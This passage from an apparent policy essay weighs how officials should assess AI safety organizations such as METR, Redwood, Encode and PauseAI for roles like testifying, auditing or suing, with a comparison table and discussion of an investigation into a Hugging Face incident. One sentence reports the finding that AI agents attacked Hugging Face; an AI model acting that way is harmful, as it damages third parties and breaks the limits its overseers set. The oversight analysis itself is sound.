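| Dependence on AI developers | No payment for evaluations, but needs free access to models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can supporters remove the leaders? | Unknown | Unknown | Its published structure mentions no vote for ordinary volunteers |
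| Public support for its specific demands | Not needed for measurements | Unknown | Most Americans want slower development; support for its halt is untested |
| Give evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect or audit | Yes, with secure access and a right to publish | Not without evidence of skill | Not without evidence of skill |
| Bring complaints or lawsuits | Poor fit, because it needs developers' cooperation | Possibly, for identified people who agree | Possibly, for identified people who agree |
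| Vote on binding decisions | No | No | No |

Missing facts about an organization don't count as a failure and needn't stop it from testifying, but an applicant for a stronger role should have to supply them. Encode began as a student organization, so if it claims to speak for young people, the official should ask how many young people belong to it and whether they choose its leaders. She should also ask about its relations with AI companies' employees, since it helped organize their letter "Pacing the Frontier" and might one day bring a complaint against those companies.

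PauseAI does worst on the claim to represent its volunteers, which many people would expect to be its strongest. The volunteers clearly care, but PauseAI's published structure gives them no vote on its demands. METR comes closest to qualifying for a demanding role, mainly because it doesn't need the public's permission to measure something.

An organization may also have to choose between roles. If METR could sue developers, they would have good reason to keep its staff away from anything embarrassing, which would make its inspections less effective. A regulator could let METR publish its findings and leave any lawsuit to someone else.

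### Who would do the job instead

An organization that an official is about to refuse can fairly ask who will take its place. For the Hugging Face investigation, one candidate was CrowdStrike, a commercial cybersecurity company that OpenAI had already engaged as an outside adviser. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. It has obvious expertise, but it was advising the company whose conduct was in question, and OpenAI promised in its July announcement a public report only from METR and Redwood. Anyone who rejects METR because it depends on OpenAI's cooperation would have to apply the same objection to CrowdStrike.

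A public body would have a better claim to authority. Blumenthal answers to voters and could demand an explanation in public, but he had to ask OpenAI what it had kept from the investigators. Government institutes have also had trouble keeping technical staff. The best replacement might be an agency with the legal power to obtain the records, working with outside specialists who can interpret them. OpenAI would then no longer set the terms, though METR might still do much of the analysis.

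The comparison is sound when someone is going to do the job anyway and the official applies the same tests to every candidate. If Congress holds a hearing on AI legislation, developers will be there. If Congress turned away safety organizations because of their rich donors, it would hear more from people with a direct financial interest in the result.

Comparing a safety organization with industry becomes an excuse when neither has to fill the role. An organization that wants a vote on safety rules may warn that the industry will otherwise control the decision, but a legislature can refuse them both and give the vote to officials it can dismiss. The comparison also doesn't make a good inspector a representative. Even if METR judges OpenAI's models better than OpenAI does, the public hasn't chosen either of them.

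Comparing an outside inspection with no inspection can also lower standards, because almost any terms then look acceptable and a company that knows this can offer very little. The investigators' footnote shows that they felt some of this pressure. Blumenthal wants independent audits to be mandatory, and Illinois will require them from 2028. Once the law requires an inspection, a company can't respond to a tough evaluator by inviting nobody next time, though it may still look for a more lenient one.

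### Common errors of judgment

Officials often treat expertise as a mandate without noticing. A legislator asks an evaluator whether a model can break into a bank's network and gets a clear, well-supported answer. She then asks whether the company should release the model. The evaluator sounds just as confident, but now he is also judging how much risk the bank's customers should accept for a more useful product. She should ask him to separate what he measured from what he would do about it.

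People who distrust the organizations tend to make a different mistake by treating a donor's identity as a refutation. Redwood's reliance on Coefficient's funding is a good reason to ask for Redwood's methods and look for signs of bias, but a critic still has to show what is wrong with the findings. The funding is not evidence against the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face.

A poll doesn't authorize an organization to represent the public either. Most Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but they didn't appoint PauseAI to speak for them and couldn't dismiss it if they changed their minds. A legislator can act on the poll herself because voters chose her and can replace her.

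A conflict of interest still matters after someone has disclosed it, though even careful people who avoid all these errors may assume otherwise. Readers know from a footnote in the Hugging Face report that its authors worried about putting companies off, but they can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.
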